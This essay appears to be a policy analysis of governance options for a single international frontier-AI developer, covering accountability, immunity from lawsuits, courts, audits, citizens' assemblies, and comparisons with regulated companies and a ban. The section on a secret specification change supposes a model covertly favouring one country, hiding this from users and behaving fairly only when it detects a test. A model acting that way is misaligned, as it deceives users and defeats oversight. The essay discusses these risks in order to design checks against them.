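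If the International Agreement worked as intended, it would pass this test on one subject. Every country would have to obey the training limit, and the coalition could change the limit, judge violations and destroy the hardware of anyone who disobeyed. Ordinary members would have little more say than outsiders, since the executive council can amend the agreement without their votes. But the United States and China would be the real rulers, rather than the organisation.

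Most people would accept some narrow rule over outsiders for a good enough cause. Britain had a treaty with Brazil that let its navy search Brazilian ships for slaves. When the treaty lapsed in 1845, the British Parliament passed a law that let the navy go on seizing slave ships. In 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours to seize them, and Brazil banned the trade that year. Britain overrode Brazil's sovereignty over the slave trade but did not govern the rest of Brazilian life, and few people now think it should have deferred to Brazil.

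A supporter of force against AI holdouts could use the same argument if the danger were clear enough, but it fits a universal ban better than a monopoly. Britain had outlawed the slave trade for its own subjects in 1807, and the United States and China would have to obey the International Agreement's limit themselves. A monopoly's members would use sanctions, and perhaps bombs, to stop others from building a technology that they themselves continued to build and profit from.

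## Courts, oversight and democratic accountability

A monopoly that can punish states for breaking its rules might also break rules itself. Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, define accountability as a relationship in which some people have the right to hold others to a set of standards, judge whether the others have met them, and impose sanctions if they have not. Judging requires enough information, so a board is accountable only if its overseers can both see its decisions and impose sanctions such as dismissal.

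Accountability works after the fact, although the prospect of a penalty may prevent an abuse. The supermajorities and divided keys in MacAskill's plan are instead checks and balances, because they stop the board from acting until others agree. An air strike on its data centres might restrain the project, but Grant and Keohane would not call this accountability, which requires both sides to accept the standards and the right of one side to judge the other.

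### Members, users and everyone affected

People disagree about whom a powerful body should answer to. Under what Grant and Keohane call the delegation model, it answers to those who gave it power, which for a sole AI developer are the member states. Under the participation model, it answers to those its decisions affect. National elections satisfy both models, since the voters who choose a government also live under its laws. International bodies have no such elections. When Joseph Stiglitz, the World Bank's chief economist, antagonised the American government, he had to resign. Grant and Keohane think delegation should work this way, but his resignation did not make the Bank answer to the poor people its loans affect.

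Delegating power can also mean appointing either an agent or a trustee. An agent should do what its principals want, while a trustee should carry out the duties of its office, as judges do, even when the people who appointed it would prefer otherwise. If the United States held most of the votes and told the board to favour American companies, the board would obey if it were an agent and refuse if it were a trustee.

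Making the developer accountable to its users would include many people outside the member states, but exclude anyone who lost a job to AI without ever buying it. Most organisations would find it hard to be accountable to everyone they affect. Grant and Keohane point out that such a rule would give anyone who buys petrol a right to take part in OPEC's decisions on oil production. This is less of a problem for superintelligence, because it would affect everyone. Brundage argues that the project should be accountable to all of humanity because everyone would bear the risks. But humanity has no common institutions through which to act, and few people identify mainly as members of it. In a survey of 70 countries in the 1990s, only 15 percent of respondents identified primarily with their continent or the world.

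Grant and Keohane list seven mechanisms of accountability that already operate in world politics. Most would be weaker against a sole developer.

| Mechanism | How it restrains existing bodies | Effect on a sole AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Superiors dismiss or demote staff | Restrains engineers but not the board |
| Supervisory | Member states oversee the organisation | Strong, but mostly serves the largest member |
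| Fiscal | Governments withhold money | Weak once the developer earns large profits |
| Legal | Courts apply rules and penalties | Depends on the developer's immunity |
| Market | Investors and customers leave | Customers have no other lawful frontier supplier |
| Peer | Similar organisations judge one another | There are no similar organisations |
| Public reputation | Misconduct costs prestige and support | Depends on information the developer may keep secret |

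Grant and Keohane conclude that international organisations are generally more accountable than companies, campaign groups or powerful states, because governments supervise and fund them. An AI developer with its own profits would depend less on government funding, which would remove much of that restraint. Governments would still supervise it, but Grant and Keohane's main criticism of existing organisations is that they answer chiefly to powerful states.

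### Dahl's doubts about international democracy

The political theorist Robert Dahl argued in a 1999 essay that international organisations are not democratic and are unlikely to become so. He understood democracy as popular control over government decisions. He thought citizens have little control over foreign policy even in well-established democracies, because it is complicated and remote from their lives, so leaders mostly decide and the public goes along. An international body is even more remote. To control it, citizens would need international parties, public debate and elections comparable to those at home, and enough common identity for the losers to accept the results.

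Size makes this worse, because each person's share of the vote in a country of five million people is 1,600 times what it would be in a world election with eight billion voters. Dahl wanted people to recognise international bodies as systems of bargaining among officials and to count the loss of democracy against joining them, though he did not conclude that countries should never join.

Andrew Moravcsik, a political scientist whom Grant and Keohane quote, replies that critics compare the European Union with an ideal democracy instead of with real ones. National democracies also give some decisions to courts, central banks and expert regulators, and he finds that the EU insulates much the same functions from voters. This argument works well for a body with a narrow technical job, such as certifying that a model is safe to train, but poorly for one whose model specification influences the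 advice that schools, tax offices and ministries receive, since no democracy leaves all of that to experts.

Richard Falk and Andrew Strauss would answer Dahl by creating a global parliament. Grant and Keohane call such plans premature because there is not yet a global public to elect one. They prefer to limit abuses of power with whatever mechanisms are available. Dahl could accept this and keep his argument, since restraining a body well does not necessarily make it democratic.

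### Why international bodies are hard to sue

International organisations usually have immunity from national courts. Without it, a judge in the host country could order an AI project to hand over its model weights, and the host would control the project through its own legal system. But immunity also protects an organisation from lawsuits by people it has harmed.

A cholera epidemic that began in Haiti in October 2010 killed nearly 10,000 people. *Access to Justice for Victims of Cholera in Haiti* reports that epidemiological studies identified a United Nations base as the most likely source. The UN had brought in peacekeepers from Nepal, where cholera was common. The victims said that the UN did not test the peacekeepers for cholera and that sewage from their base got into a tributary of the Artibonite, a river that tens of thousands of people used for water.

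A 1946 convention gives the UN immunity from "every form of legal process" unless the UN expressly waives it, but also requires the UN to provide another way to settle private claims. The UN rejected the Haitian claims in 2013 without providing one, so the victims sued in New York. The UN never appeared in court, but the American government argued for its immunity.

In *Georges v. United Nations* (2016), the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit ruled that the UN would keep its immunity even if it had broken its duty to settle claims. The judges found no words in the treaty, such as "if" or "provided that", that made the immunity depend on the duty. They also gave "great weight" to the US government's reading of the treaty. The same immunity blocked a later suit, *LaVenture v. United Nations*. The UN apologised in December 2016 and announced a $400 million programme, but governments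 paid for only a small part of it.

The founders of an AI body could avoid this result with one sentence making its immunity conditional on a working claims process. They would also need to say who decides whether the process works.

Villagers in Gujarat, India, got a little further when they sued the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank that lends to private businesses, over a coal-fired power station it had helped to finance. The loan required the plant to meet environmental standards, and the villagers argued that the IFC had negligently failed to enforce them. The IFC's internal watchdog had already criticised its supervision of the project, but could not order the IFC to pay compensation.

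In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court sided with the villagers on the main legal point, holding that the relevant American law gives international organisations only the immunity that foreign governments now have, which does not cover some commercial activities. This is a default, and a founding treaty can set a different level of immunity.

The villagers still lost. The D.C. Circuit held in *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2021) that the core of their complaint was harmful conduct in India, even though the IFC had made its lending decisions in Washington. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case again in April 2022, according to SCOTUSblog's *Jam v. International Finance Corporation*.

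Selling AI is a commercial activity, so an AI body with only the default immunity could face some lawsuits in the United States. Suppose its board decided in Washington to change a model, and the change harmed a hospital in Kenya. The hospital would have a stronger case than the villagers did, because no separate company ran the model. But a court might still decide that the injury in Kenya was the core of the case, and the treaty could rule out the lawsuit.

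Many international organisations have internal tribunals, but these mostly hear employment disputes. In 2002 the member states of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons dismissed its head, José Bustani, after a campaign led by the United States. An international administrative tribunal ruled the next year that his dismissal was unlawful and awarded him damages, but by then his successor had been in office for about a year. The World Bank has an inspection panel that investigates complaints from people its projects may have harmed, but the panel reports to the Bank's board and cannot compel it to do anything.

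### The Coal and Steel Community's court and assembly

The European Coal and Steel Community gave outsiders much stronger rights. Its court could annul a decision if the High Authority had exceeded its legal powers, ignored an essential procedure, broken the treaty or used its powers for an improper purpose. Member states could bring cases. Coal and steel companies could too, but only against decisions that concerned them individually or general rules that they thought misused the Authority's powers against them.

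The court first used this power in its first judgment, in December 1954, when it sided with France and annulled a rule that let steel companies depart slightly from their published prices. In 1956 an Italian steel company, Meroni, challenged a charge that the High Authority had demanded under a scheme to share the cost of imported scrap. The Authority had left the scheme's operation to bodies set up under Belgian private law. In 1958 the court annulled the demand, partly because the Authority had given these bodies wide discretion without the safeguards that bound the Authority itself, such as the duty to explain its decisions. Under the same principle, an AI board could not avoid its obligations by leaving sensitive choices to a contractor.

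The Community's assembly consisted of 78 members of national parliaments. By a two-thirds vote on the annual report, it could force the whole High Authority to resign, but it never did so. The later European Parliament had a similar power over the European Commission. Paul van Buitenen, a Commission auditor, gave the Parliament evidence of fraud and favouritism, and the Commission suspended him on half pay. The Parliament and the Commission then agreed to have independent experts investigate. In 1999 the experts published a damning report, and when the Parliament seemed ready to dismiss the commissioners, all of them resigned.

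Van Buitenen supplied information, the experts judged it, and the Parliament could impose a penalty. The system also depended on its member states' willingness to obey. No state in the Coal and Steel Community could have run Western Europe's industry alone, but the largest member of an AI monopoly might be able to continue without the others.

### Lotteries, assemblies and audits

Brundage wants "decentralized decision-making over centralized capabilities". He compares his coalition to an electricity company, which may have a monopoly but must serve everyone on terms a government sets. Governments and the public would help decide how the AI should behave and how much risk to accept, for instance whether a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe is tolerable in return for a more capable system. Higher-stakes decisions would need approval from a wider range of people.

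He also suggests choosing some of the decision-makers by lot. A government with a secret AI project might vote to slow the coalition so that its own project could catch up, while randomly chosen people would have no such stake. A panel of 100 people drawn at random from the world's population would include about four Americans. This would make it hard for any one country to dominate the panel, but it would also be hard to persuade the United States to accept the panel's decisions as binding.

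In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (August 2026), the political theorist Landemore proposes a global process in three stages. AI companies would first use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should do and never do, and produce a draft constitution within months. Participants in online discussions would then revise the draft. Finally, local and national citizens' assemblies would lead to a global assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the draft. Tech Policy Press' *Could a Global Citizens Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race* reports that a permanent Global Citizens' Assembly had already begun in September 2024, with support from Brazil, Ireland, Vanuatu and others.

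Public input can also improve a model. Landemore cites a 2023 experiment in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project collected principles from about 1,000 Americans. A model trained on these principles was less biased in some respects than one trained on Anthropic's own. But when Anthropic wrote a new constitution for Claude in January 2026, it relied on a small internal team, a few outside experts and the model itself.

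Landemore acknowledges that chatbot users are not a representative sample of humanity, and that an investigation by *The Economist* found that models' values were often more extreme than those of the average person in any of the countries surveyed. She also accepts that no court could enforce her constitution, though it would have moral weight, like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. She expects anyone who flouted it to lose reputation, and anyone who refused to take part to lose access to joint safety research and favourable supplies of chips. These penalties would work poorly against a sole developer that controlled much of the research and the chips, and her plan includes no investigator to establish that someone had broken the rules. Citizens' assemblies may also suit some subjects better than others, a question Xiyue (2026) examines in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and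 Should Not—Decide*. An assembly could sensibly debate whether an AI should be allowed to favour its owner's country, but it would need technical help to find out whether a particular AI does.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* focuses on getting information to the right people. It proposes an internal audit team to check compliance with safety rules and look for weaknesses in them. The auditors might work under a special inspector general, like the one the United States created to monitor the reconstruction of Afghanistan. Engineers could raise concerns through a dissent channel that had to resolve disputes instead of merely recording them. To keep the engineer anonymous, a representative would argue the case before a panel from outside the engineer's chain of command. The engineer could appeal the panel's decision.

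The paper also calls for stronger protection for whistleblowers. American law protects contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but an engineer may be unable to prove that an AI system is dangerous until it causes harm. The paper therefore discusses protecting anyone who reasonably believes that speaking out would make a catastrophe less likely.

The paper proposes these measures for a project run by the American government and treats the concentration of power as outside its scope. The project's board would have the final say on technical safety, with an independent inspector and Congress as further checks. An international project would have no comparable legislature overseeing it. An auditor who could report only to the board would be useless if the board were at fault.

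### A secret change to the specification

Suppose Intelsat for AGI exists and somebody adds an unpublished line to the model specification. The line instructs the model to lean slightly towards American interests when a question affects them, and not to tell the user. If Brazil's trade ministry then asks for negotiating advice, it gets a plausible plan that concedes a little too much.

Forethought's draft treaty states that limits on the specification should prevent loyalty to any one country, but it does not provide for an auditor, a court or a complaints procedure.

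A formal vote would be hard to hide from the other founders, because their governors would sit on the same board. The American governor might instead act through a small committee or directly through the contractor. The other founders might also agree to the change in return for similar favours, in which case only countries without seats on the board would be harmed.

Publishing the specification would not reveal the extra line, but outsiders could test for its effects. They could give the model pairs of identical negotiations with the countries' roles reversed and count how often it favoured the United States. A fair model would do so in about half the pairs. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a bias of size *d* at the usual 5 percent level of significance, testers need about

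n = 7.84 × 0.25 / d²

pairs. If the model favours the United States in 55 percent of pairs, *d* is 0.05 and about 800 pairs are enough. If it does so in 51 percent, they need nearly 20,000, which is still affordable.

The test fails if the model behaves fairly whenever it recognises a test, and *Safety Features* warns that models can learn to distinguish testing from real use. The test is also likely to miss rare bias. If the model misbehaves in one relevant conversation in 100,000, a random sample of 10,000 has less than a 10 percent chance of including even one case.

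Engineers who knew about the change would be a better source. If 50 people knew and each independently had a 5 percent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be about 92 percent (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). If only five people knew, it would be about 23 percent. As AI systems took over more of the training, fewer people would need to know. Brundage wants the project to make clear who can change a model's behaviour. Perhaps the project should also require several people from different countries to approve each change.

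An engineer who reported the change might face prosecution for revealing secrets. Brundage distinguishes keeping the weights secure from keeping the whole project secret, and argues that too much secrecy would keep out useful criticism. The treaty could protect engineers who disclosed a breach of the specification to an independent court, but not those who published the weights. Judges and lawyers with security clearance could examine sensitive evidence in private, and the court could publish its reasons without the sensitive parts.

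Japan, as a founder, could complain to the board, but Brazil could not, even if it were in good standing and the treaty promised that members would respect its sovereignty. A Brazilian company could rely only on its contract, and the project might have immunity.

The International Court of Justice could not hear a lawsuit against the project, since only states can be parties to its cases. It could hear Japan's case against the United States if both had accepted its jurisdiction, for example in the founding treaty. American courts would give considerable weight to their own government's view of the treaty, even though that government had gained from the change.

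A court like the Coal and Steel Community's would be much better, because it could annul the change as a misuse of power. The founders would also have to let outsiders bring cases, since outsiders would be the most likely victims. But they would need to protect the court. In 2005 Grant and Keohane described the World Trade Organization as the main exception to the rule that powerful states do not submit to outside supervision. The United States later blocked new appointments to the organization's appeals body, which has been unable to decide cases since December 2019. The AI monopoly's court could avoid this if judges stayed in office until their successors took over.

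The judges would also struggle to know whether to trust the experts' evidence. Auditors examining a superhuman model would probably need AI to help them, and the best available AI would be the one under investigation. *Safety Features* suggests that its risk monitors might use the project's own models for forecasting, with the board's approval. Weinberg (2026) argues in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* that public consultation has a related weakness, because democratic institutions do not yet have the capacity to govern discussions that use AI.

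Auditors could keep an unaltered earlier model, but within a year it might be far less capable than the model under investigation. They could also commission a second model from a separate team for comparison, but this would partly undo the monopoly.

Suppose the court nevertheless ruled against the board. Deleting the secret line would not be enough if engineers had already trained the model to follow it. The court would have to order the project to withdraw the model and restore an earlier version, and someone would have to enforce that order in data centres on American territory. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had acted illegally by supporting rebels in Nicaragua and mining its harbours. The United States rejected the ruling and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply.

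MacAskill's draft has a similar weakness. Enforcing the organisation's agreements counts as a major decision, so the United States could block enforcement against itself. The treaty could prohibit a member from voting on its own case, but the United States would still control the chips.

Hardware controls might help prevent tampering. An auditor could calculate a digital fingerprint of each approved model, a short number that changes if anyone alters the weights. The project's chips would run only models whose fingerprints the auditor had signed, and the court could order the auditor to withdraw a signature. The fingerprint would also need to cover the model's standing instructions, or someone could add a secret instruction there. This would stop unapproved changes, but not a secret loyalty that the auditor had missed, and the United States might eventually bypass the controls on chips it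 held.

A ruling could also come too late. The villagers in Gujarat sued in 2015 and lost their last appeal seven years later. If capability doubled every 3.5 months over those seven years, the project would end up about 17 million times as capable as when the case began. The court would therefore need the power to suspend a disputed model within days. *Safety Features* offers a partial precedent. It proposes letting any engineer halt a training run briefly and requiring more senior approval for a longer pause. The board would decide whether to resume, but in a case against the board, the court would have to make that decision.

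## One developer compared with the alternatives

Even with an effective court above it, a sole developer of frontier AI would have more power than any company has now. But a world without a monopoly could also end up under the control of a few people, so the two risks need comparing. The worst outcome in either case is lock-in, in which an institution or a set of values becomes practically impossible to change, as with a dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow.

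### Permanent rule with and without a monopoly

A monopoly makes it more likely that some project will become strong enough to dominate the world, because the law holds everyone else back. It may also make the people in charge of that project less likely to keep power for themselves, because several governments share control.

Let *L* be the chance that one project gains a decisive strategic advantage, and *K* the chance that whoever controls that project then makes their rule permanent. The chance of permanent rule by this route is *L* × *K*. Suppose that without a monopoly *L* is 30 percent and *K* is 50 percent, which gives 15 percent. If a monopoly raises *L* to 80 percent, it reduces this risk only if it also lowers *K* to below about 19 percent (0.15 / 0.8).

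These numbers are invented, but they show where people disagree. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion to put one project in charge whatever governments do might set *L* at 80 percent in both cases. A monopoly then helps if it reduces *K* at all. Someone who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI is a normal technology would put *L* near zero without a monopoly. In their view, an effective ban on rivals might create a new danger.

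### The case for one developer

The best argument for a monopoly is that it could pause development. MacAskill thinks that being able to pause for even a few months at a time during an intelligence explosion could be hugely valuable. A company with close rivals could hardly risk doing so. If capability doubled every month, a three-month pause would put it behind by a factor of eight. A monopoly could also choose what to build first and put off the military uses that competitors would feel forced to develop.

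Having fewer developers also means fewer chances for one of them to make a fatal mistake. If five developers each had a 5 percent chance of losing control of their AI, the chance that at least one did so would be about 23 percent (1 − 0.95⁵), assuming their failures are independent. If they used similar methods, they might all fail or all succeed, and the number of developers would matter much less.

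A single project would probably be harder to steal from. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company had reached the third of five security levels defined by RAND, an American research organisation. A company at the third level can probably keep out criminal gangs and disloyal staff, but not the most capable governments. However, thieves would try harder to steal from a project that had the world's only frontier models.

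The remaining argument is that several governments could restrain one another. MacAskill points out that few democratic leaders want to be dictators, so the median leader in a group is much less likely to want to be one than a leader picked at random. If each of nine leaders independently had a 20 percent chance of wanting autocratic rule, the chance that at least five of them did would be only about 2 percent. MacAskill's design lacks this protection on ordinary decisions, because the United States can outvote the rest.

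A powerful partner can also shut the others out of a joint project. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, gives the example of Britain after the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed in writing that full cooperation on atomic energy would continue after the war unless both countries agreed to end it. But in 1946 Congress passed the McMahon Act, which cut Britain off from the technology it had helped to develop. Britain then built its own bomb at great expense. Under an AI monopoly, a partner shut out in the same way would already have promised not to develop frontier AI of its own.

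### The case against one developer

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, makes the most careful argument against centralising development. Their best guess is that centralising is "probably net bad" because it would concentrate power, but they consider the answer very unclear. They discuss a single Western project closely tied to the American government, so their argument applies better to MacAskill's design than to a global body.

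The main worry about a single project is that it would be easier to capture. When several companies develop advanced AI, outsiders have access to more than one company's models, and rival experts have the skill and the motive to expose a developer that has trained a secret loyalty into its AI. A monopoly would have fewer such critics. It would also have no commercial need to sell its best systems, and could keep them for its own use.

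The founders could require the monopoly to sell its services widely and accept outside checks. Hadshar and Davidson reply that the monopoly would then serve customers only because policy required it, whereas a company with competitors has to serve them to survive. They have not seen a plan that would reliably stop a very powerful project from ignoring the checks placed on it.

If a monopoly's scientists chose the wrong approach to alignment, no rival laboratory would be trying a different one. Competition can encourage developers to cut corners, but it also gives them a reason to publish safety research, criticise one another's systems and build products that customers trust. An engineer who thought the monopoly reckless could resign, but would have no more careful frontier laboratory to join.

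The monopoly might also be badly run. Belfield compares his allied partnership to the F-35 fighter programme, in which the United States shared costs and technology with allies and contractors. That programme became notorious for delays and overspending. Some supporters of a monopoly might welcome a slow project, but slowness is safe only if the ban holds, since a secret or foreign rival could use the time to catch up.

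Hadshar and Davidson doubt that centralising would ease the race with China. A project that combined all Western computing power might gain a bigger lead, and so have more time to pause later. But China might respond by centralising too, or by trying harder to steal the model weights. And if politicians had justified the project as a way to beat China, they would find it hard to slow down at the crucial moment.

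They also list ways they could be wrong. Perhaps only a single project could be secure enough, or regulation might fail to control competing companies, or China might lack the chips to speed up. They put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 percent and accept that a higher figure might change their conclusion.

### Designs between one project and many

Hadshar and Davidson think the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects. They also suggest designs in between. A central project could be limited to pretraining and safety testing, and required to share models nearly as capable as its best with private companies, which would adapt and sell them. Alternatively, several companies could keep building frontier AI, but they would need a central body's approval before training anything significantly more capable.

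Another suggestion is to make the leading project sell its competitors the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective computation of its best one. Effective computation includes improvements in algorithms as well as extra chips. If training runs grow 3.7-fold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, effective computation grows about 11-fold a year, so competitors would be at most about 11 months behind. The lag would shrink in an intelligence explosion. If effective computation grew tenfold in a month, competitors would be a month behind.

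This rule reduces *L* directly by limiting how far ahead anyone can get. But it would spread near-frontier weights among more companies, any of which might have them stolen. The rule should therefore appeal more to people who mainly fear dictatorship than to people who mainly fear misuse.

### Private companies, one country or the United Nations

MacAskill compares his international project with regulated private companies, a project run by the American government alone, and one led by the United Nations. He considers the international project the most desirable of the feasible options, but says he is not confident. His main doubt is whether it would be better than well-regulated companies, because it would be an unusual form of government, might make worse and more bureaucratic decisions, and would concentrate power.

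Regulated competition needs the least change and keeps several centres of power. Experience in other industries suggests it would also produce more innovation and lower prices. Its weakness is that one company might still pull far ahead. MacAskill and Hadshar point out that companies' governing bodies were not designed to hold political power. They also expect that the government would intervene before a company gained such power, which would result in a hastily set up national project.

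Hadshar and Davidson reply that a government can be heavily involved without merging the companies, as it is with defence contractors. They also doubt that rising costs will leave only one developer. If *n* companies share total revenue *R* equally and each has to spend *C* on training, all can make a profit as long as *n* is less than *R*/*C*. With $3.5 trillion in revenue and training costs of $1 trillion each, three companies could make a profit. Price competition would reduce the revenue, so the real number might be lower.

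A project run by one government would be easier to protect and quicker to set up than an international one. It would also be more frightening to everyone else. Belfield ranks a private project, a national project and an American-led allied partnership on seven criteria:

| Criterion | Private | National | Allied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |
| Secure | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |
| Safe | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |
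| Non-adversarial | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |
| Peaceful | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |
| Hard to misuse | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |
| Feasible | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |

Belfield ranks the allied partnership first on five criteria, but the rankings are his judgments and do not show how large the differences are. A partnership that is slightly safer but much less likely to happen may not be worth campaigning for. His misuse ranking for the national project is more persuasive, since a leader who wanted to use AI against opponents at home would have no foreign partners to overrule.

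A project led by the United Nations would be the most legitimate and the most likely to include China. MacAskill thinks it would be less feasible, would require more concessions to authoritarian governments, and could get stuck in the Security Council. A veto there would stop development if the Council had to approve each large training run, but would let it continue if the Council had to approve each pause. Bostrom adds that it would be very hard to keep secrets in a project with staff from nearly 200 countries.

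### Open global investment

Bostrom suggests leaving AGI development to companies while letting people and governments around the world buy shares in them. The host country, presumably the United States, would regulate the companies and promise not to confiscate them. He describes the model as close to the present situation and supports it without great conviction.

Bostrom's open global investment model is compatible with a monopoly. He is neutral between one company and several, and in the single-company version the government could refuse to license any others. Foreign rivals would still own part of that company, so they would have less reason to race against it or sabotage it. Bostrom accepts that at present this would not persuade them to give up their own projects.

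Bostrom argues that his model would be less unequal than an American national project, which would exclude 95.8 percent of humanity. He compares them using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. The coefficient is perhaps 0.90 to 0.92 for world share ownership, and would be about 0.96 for a national project that belonged equally to all Americans.

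By the same measure, MacAskill's international project does better than either, with a figure of about 0.8 for its equity. This assumes that each country divides its stake equally among its citizens, and it excludes the 23 percent reserved for later investors. The United States would still own most of the equity, but the other founders and the countries in good standing would get more than they would probably buy on the stock market.

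Owning shares might also bring very little control. In Bostrom's illustration, ordinary shares carry one vote each, a second class carries 10, and a third, which might go to founders and other key parties, carries 1,000. If 90 percent of the shares are ordinary, 9 percent are in the second class and 1 percent are in the third, the third class has about 85 percent of the votes (1,000 / 1,180). Bostrom says that profits and votes should ideally be widely spread, but founders would have to agree to that.

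He also thinks property law may protect foreign partners better than a treaty would. The US Congress can override a treaty with a later statute, but the Constitution forbids the government to take private property without due process and fair compensation, and foreign shareholders can sue.

One of his own examples suggests this protection is limited. In 1868 the United States promised the Black Hills of South Dakota to the Sioux by treaty, then seized them after prospectors found gold. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award to the Sioux of about $100 million, which they have refused because they want the land. Shareholders in an AGI company might likewise get a fair price for their shares after the government had taken control of superintelligence.

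Other people object to who would get rich. One reader of Bostrom's paper thought his model would legitimise enormous rewards for people who had made the world more dangerous. This reader had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion, so as not to encourage a race that might end in catastrophe. By August 2025 Anthropic was planning to raise money at a valuation of $170 billion. Governments could tax the largest fortunes more heavily, but taxes that took nearly everything would amount to the confiscation that Bostrom wants to rule out.

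### Two objections from people who fear catastrophe

Some of the people most worried about AI oppose a joint international developer for reasons mostly unrelated to world government. They point out that it could lose control of its AI just as a company could. The reason for a compute limit is that nobody knows how to build more capable systems safely, and a treaty would not change that. If models just above the limit are safe, governments will want to build them too, and if they may not be safe, the international developer should not build them either.

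A supporter of a monopoly can answer that careful development is less dangerous than a race, even if it is not safe. That answer is good if a careful developer could solve the remaining problems in a few years, but poor if it would need decades, because members would probably lose patience and tell the project to continue.

The other objection is that politicians would probably build the laboratory, which would bring jobs and prestige, but leave out the ban, which would mean confronting the most valuable companies in the world. The partnership of "bridge powers" that Popa-Fabre and colleagues recommend, for example, would be an additional developer of frontier models. Bostrom agrees that an international project would not by itself remove its competitors, and doubts that any version feasible today would be large enough to get a commanding lead. A campaign for a monopoly could therefore result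 in one more competing developer.

### A ban with inspectors

People who accept these objections usually want to ban superintelligence for everyone and create an inspectorate modelled on the IAEA. Belfield describes one way an auditor could check data centres, by sending a coded challenge to randomly chosen chips. If a chip does not reply in time, it may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use, but not what it is computing.

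A working ban would make *L* much smaller, because nobody would have a superintelligence. The states that enforce it could still abuse their inspection powers or build the forbidden technology in secret.

Even supporters of a ban disagree about how much it would reduce the risk of lock-in. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compare four possible futures and rate an international halt as low risk for loss of control, misuse and war, but medium risk for bad lock-in. They give today's lightly regulated competition the same medium rating for lock-in, and give only an American national project a high one.

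Later that year, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the same two researchers and their colleagues argued that the present course carries a greater authoritarian risk than a halt. Without a halt, they expect a private company to build superintelligence and perhaps one to ten people to control it. This argument is plausible if superintelligence arrives soon and obeys its owners. If it does not arrive for decades, the halt would bring the new inspection powers without preventing much.

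A halt would also postpone the benefits of more advanced AI, possibly for decades. The researchers worry that a country could break out of the halt quickly, because their plan lets existing chips remain in use. Destroying the chips would give other countries more time to respond but would take away useful AI that people already have.

Slowing development is an option between a halt and a race. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and four co-authors want governments to spread the development of superintelligence over many years, perhaps a decade, instead of a single year. They say this would give society more time to solve problems such as concentrated power.

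Support for banning superintelligence grew in 2026. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes bills in the United States and Britain. *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (Axios, 2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban. In Britain, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support a bill by the MP Alex Sobel, but the government said that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). A commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, argues that Britain should ban superintelligence at home first and then build a coalition of states. A British ban would be valuable mostly for persuading other countries.

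### What became of MAGIC

Andrea Miotti, who co-wrote the MAGIC proposal in 2023, runs the non-profit ControlAI and is now one of the best-known campaigners for prohibition. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (23 September 2026), he urged governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning.

Miotti had explained the policy more fully in June in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026), where he calls an international prohibition "the only solution". Countries would ban superintelligence at home, verify one another's compliance, and use export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence to deter anyone outside the agreement. The essay does not propose a joint developer or any exemption from the ban.

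Miotti may not have given up the idea. *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan he presented on the Future of Life Institute Podcast, aims first to prevent superintelligence for 20 years, then to build stable international institutions, and finally to develop powerful AI under human control. One reader described GUARD, the plan's proposed international body, as a kind of Manhattan Project with a ban on competitors. The later version of MAGIC is dated September 2025, only nine months before the June essay.

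He may therefore still want a joint developer eventually and think that the ban has to come first. But he argued in June that there is no technical solution in sight for keeping humans in control of AI vastly more capable than themselves. If that is true, an international laboratory should not build superintelligence either.

### The options side by side

| Option | Ability to slow down | Who could check those in charge | Likeliest route to permanent rule | Main obstacle |
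|---|---|---|---|---|
| International monopoly | High, if the ban holds | Member governments | One member or the staff take over | States must give up their own projects |
| Regulated companies | Low, unless regulators slow everyone | Rivals, regulators and courts | One company pulls far ahead | Regulators must keep up |
| One national project | Depends on its lead over foreign rivals | Domestic institutions; foreign threats | The country's leader takes over | Other countries may race or attack |
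| UN-led project | High, if the major powers join | Nearly all governments | A few major powers or the staff take over | The United States must share control |
| Open global investment | Low with several companies, higher with one | Shareholders, courts and the host government | Founders or the host government take over | Foreigners must trust the host's law |
| Ban with inspectors | Highest | Member governments | An enforcing state abuses its powers or cheats | The United States and China must agree |

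### Which beliefs lead to which choice

The comparison depends most on beliefs about alignment. Suppose someone considers an AI catastrophe and permanent dictatorship equally bad, and thinks a monopoly would halve the risk of catastrophe. If they put that risk at 8 percent without a monopoly, they should accept one only if it adds less than 4 percentage points to the risk of dictatorship, but at 50 percent the limit rises to 25 points. Hadshar and Davidson put the risk below 10 percent, which is a large part of why they give so much weight to concentrated power.

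Great pessimism about alignment also weakens the case for a monopoly. Someone who thinks that even a careful developer would probably fail might expect a monopoly to reduce the risk only from 50 to 45 percent, and a ban to reduce it to 20 percent. A monopoly therefore appeals most to people who think that alignment requires a long pause and that one project could solve it during that pause.

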